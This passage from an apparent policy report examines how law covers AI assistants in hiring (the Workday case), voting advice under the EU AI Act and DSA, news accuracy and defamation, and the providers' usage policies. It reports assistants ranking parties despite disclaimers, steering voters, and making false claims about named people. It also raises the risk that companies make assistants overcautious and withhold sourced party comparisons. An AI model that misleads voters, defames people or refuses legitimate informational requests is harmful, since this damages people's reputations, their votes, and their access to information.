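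Mobley had never applied to work for Workday, and American employment discrimination law mainly covers employers, employment agencies and their agents. In January 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of his complaint because it did not show that Workday was any of these, but she allowed him to amend it.

On 12 July 2024 Lin accepted Mobley's new argument that Workday could be an agent of the employers that used it. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that these customers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, had supported the agent theory. Lin also ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it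 recruited candidates for employers.

Workday had compared itself to a company that trains people to use Excel and then gets blamed for its customers' accounts. Before the hearing, Lin asked both sides about a harder hypothetical case, described in O'Hagan Meyer's *Can AI Discriminate?*, in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that excludes graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers don't know it does. If only employers can be liable, it is hard to see who would be liable for the intentional discrimination, because the employers did not intend it and the law would not cover the vendor.

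The agent theory closes this gap without making every software company liable. A spreadsheet only displays what the recruiter enters, while Workday's software allegedly decides which applicants advance. The ruling let Mobley pursue only claims of disparate impact, according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024), and did not find that Workday had discriminated on purpose. Disparate impact claims concern practices that put one group at a disadvantage regardless of intent, so audit methods that compare groups' selection rates are directly relevant.

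In May 2025 Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. A month earlier President Trump had ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. That order makes private lawsuits like this one more important.

The latest major ruling, on 22 June 2026, concerned California's discrimination law. Workday argued that the law didn't protect applicants who lived and sought jobs outside the state. Judge Lin disagreed at this stage because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Miller (2026) reports in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* that the company now has to defend itself against nationwide claims. If this reasoning survives, California's law could protect applicants across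 the country from tools built by the many AI companies based in California.

None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools discriminated, or whether OpenAI could be an agent of a manager who pastes résumés into ChatGPT. The manager has delegated some of the judgement, but OpenAI has not agreed to screen applicants and may not know that it is doing so. The argument for agency looks stronger against a company that sells a screening product built on OpenAI's model.

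### Political advice under the AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk list also includes systems intended to influence how people vote, if those people see the output directly. A chatbot that a party builds to win over voters clearly qualifies. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also includes AI systems that recommend the party closest to a user's views. A traditional voting advice application with fixed questions and a fixed formula does not qualify, because it isn't an AI system in the legal sense. Providers could still offer a high-risk system, but they would have to control its risks.

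The draft guidelines are less clear about general assistants. A system must be "specifically intended" to affect votes, not just capable of it. This would exclude ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer for that purpose. But the draft also exempts general-purpose systems that have sufficient safeguards, such as a clear refusal to give voting advice, which suggests that an assistant without them may be covered. The general rule about broadly marketed products also suggests this. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* reads the draft as covering chatbots that lack safeguards, but complains that the point is buried and asks the Commission to state it explicitly.

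A disclaimer alone probably shouldn't qualify for the exemption if the assistant then ranks the parties, as ChatGPT and Gemini often did in Liberties' Hungarian test. Regulators would need to test what assistants do, because a company's written policy would show only that the assistant is meant to refuse.

The exemption also gives companies a reason to make their assistants too cautious. It covers neutral facts about voting procedures and "objective information on parties and candidates", with links to official websites as the example. A sourced comparison of what each party proposes on rents would probably qualify, but a cautious lawyer might advise against offering it. The final guidelines, due by the end of 2026, could easily settle this by adding such a comparison to the examples.

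In any case, these rules start too late for the French presidential election in April 2027.

### Chatbots as search engines

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), will apply sooner. It imposes its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT had long since passed that threshold, but lawyers disagreed about whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it is, because the law should classify a service by what it does for its users.

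On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), making it the first AI chatbot to get this status (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The Commission did so because ChatGPT responds to users' questions, including by searching the web (EMARKETER, *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. It has until the end of December to comply, according to PPC Land (2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*), or until January, according to Slaughter and May (*ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*).

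Under the DSA, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to elections, public debate and fundamental rights, and pay for a yearly independent audit. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. Steering most left-wing voters to one party, as several assistants did in the Dutch test, looks like the kind of risk that OpenAI would have to examine, although the DSA does not require any particular answer to be right. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many open questions to be answered only as the Commission supervises the company.

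The threshold excludes smaller assistants, however bad their advice. That makes sense for a law about risks to society as a whole, but it doesn't help voters who use those assistants.

### One question in three places

Brazil regulates voting advice much more directly. Its electoral court writes binding rules for each election. The 2024 rules applied mostly to campaigns, which had to label AI-generated material and could not use deepfakes or a chatbot posing as the candidate. The March 2026 ban on voting advice applies to AI assistants.

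Countries differ on whether ChatGPT may tell users which candidate best fits their views. Brazil's rules forbid it to recommend one. In the United States, no federal law prevents it from answering, and a ban would probably be challenged on constitutional free-speech grounds. In Germany, ChatGPT may also answer, but OpenAI will soon have to account for the effect of such answers on elections, and from December 2027 it may have to treat ChatGPT as a high-risk system. OpenAI can meet all these rules by having ChatGPT refuse everywhere or by giving different answers in different countries.

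### News and the limits of defamation law

No comparable law requires AI assistants to answer news questions accurately. The AI Act has no high-risk category for news. Its transparency rules require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark generated text in a form that software can detect, but neither measure shows whether an answer is accurate. The Omnibus gave companies until 2 December 2026 to add the marking to systems already on the market.

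The DSA may help a little, since OpenAI has to consider fundamental rights, including the freedom and pluralism of the media. This could cover a tendency to rely on state media or to credit outlets with claims they never made, but it is less likely to cover an occasional incorrect figure.

Defamation law applies only when a false statement damages the reputation of an identifiable person or organization. Neither the voter who got the wrong deadline in Arizona nor a reader who was told that Francis was still Pope could use it.

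Even people whom an assistant has falsely accused may lose in court. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the American radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. But in September 2025 a German court ordered xAI to stop Grok from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded. Campact only wanted the claim to stop, whereas Walters wanted damages. Still, a general warning that an assistant makes mistakes is not a complete defence everywhere.

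European data protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate, so people can use it to challenge false statements by AI assistants. In 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection regulator that ChatGPT had described a man as the murderer of his own children, though he had never been accused of any crime. The law protects people only against errors about themselves.

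Media law mostly applies to publishers and broadcasters. In Britain, broadcasters must report news with due accuracy and impartiality, and the regulator can fine those that don't. In Norway, people can complain to the press council about a newspaper that names a child victim, but the council would have no say if ChatGPT gave the same name to thousands of readers, because OpenAI doesn't belong to the Norwegian press's system of self-regulation.

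### The providers' own rules

Where the law is silent, the companies' usage policies may be the only rules. They are contracts between the AI company and its customers:

| Company and policy date | Employment decisions | Journalism | Elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | No automated high-stakes decisions without human review | No specific rule | No campaigning, election interference or discouraging people from voting |
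| Anthropic, September 2025 | Review by a qualified person, and disclosure that AI was used | Same as for employment | No deceptive or disruptive interference, and no targeting of voters |
| Google, December 2024 | No automated decisions that affect people's rights without human supervision | No specific rule | No misleading claims about democratic processes |

All three companies require human involvement in hiring decisions, which is weak protection if the reviewer sees only a shortlist. None requires a bias audit. Anthropic's rules on employment and journalism apply only to consumer-facing uses, and it is debatable whether a score that only a recruiter sees counts as consumer-facing.

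Anthropic is the only one of the three companies with a rule specifically for professional journalism. The rule would require an editor to check an article that Claude wrote for a newspaper. It doesn't cover answers to readers who ask Claude directly for the day's news, although they are less able than an editor to spot a mistake. The election rules similarly prohibit campaigns from using ChatGPT to canvass voters but don't prevent it from naming a party when a voter asks.

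Most of what is known about enforcement concerns elections. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, because OpenAI's rules banned political campaigning. It has also published reports on accounts it closed for covert influence operations. The companies have published much less about how they enforce their hiring rules, and compliance with those rules is harder to check. A provider may be able to detect that a customer is sending it thousands of résumés, but it can't see whether anyone reads them before the customer sends rejections.
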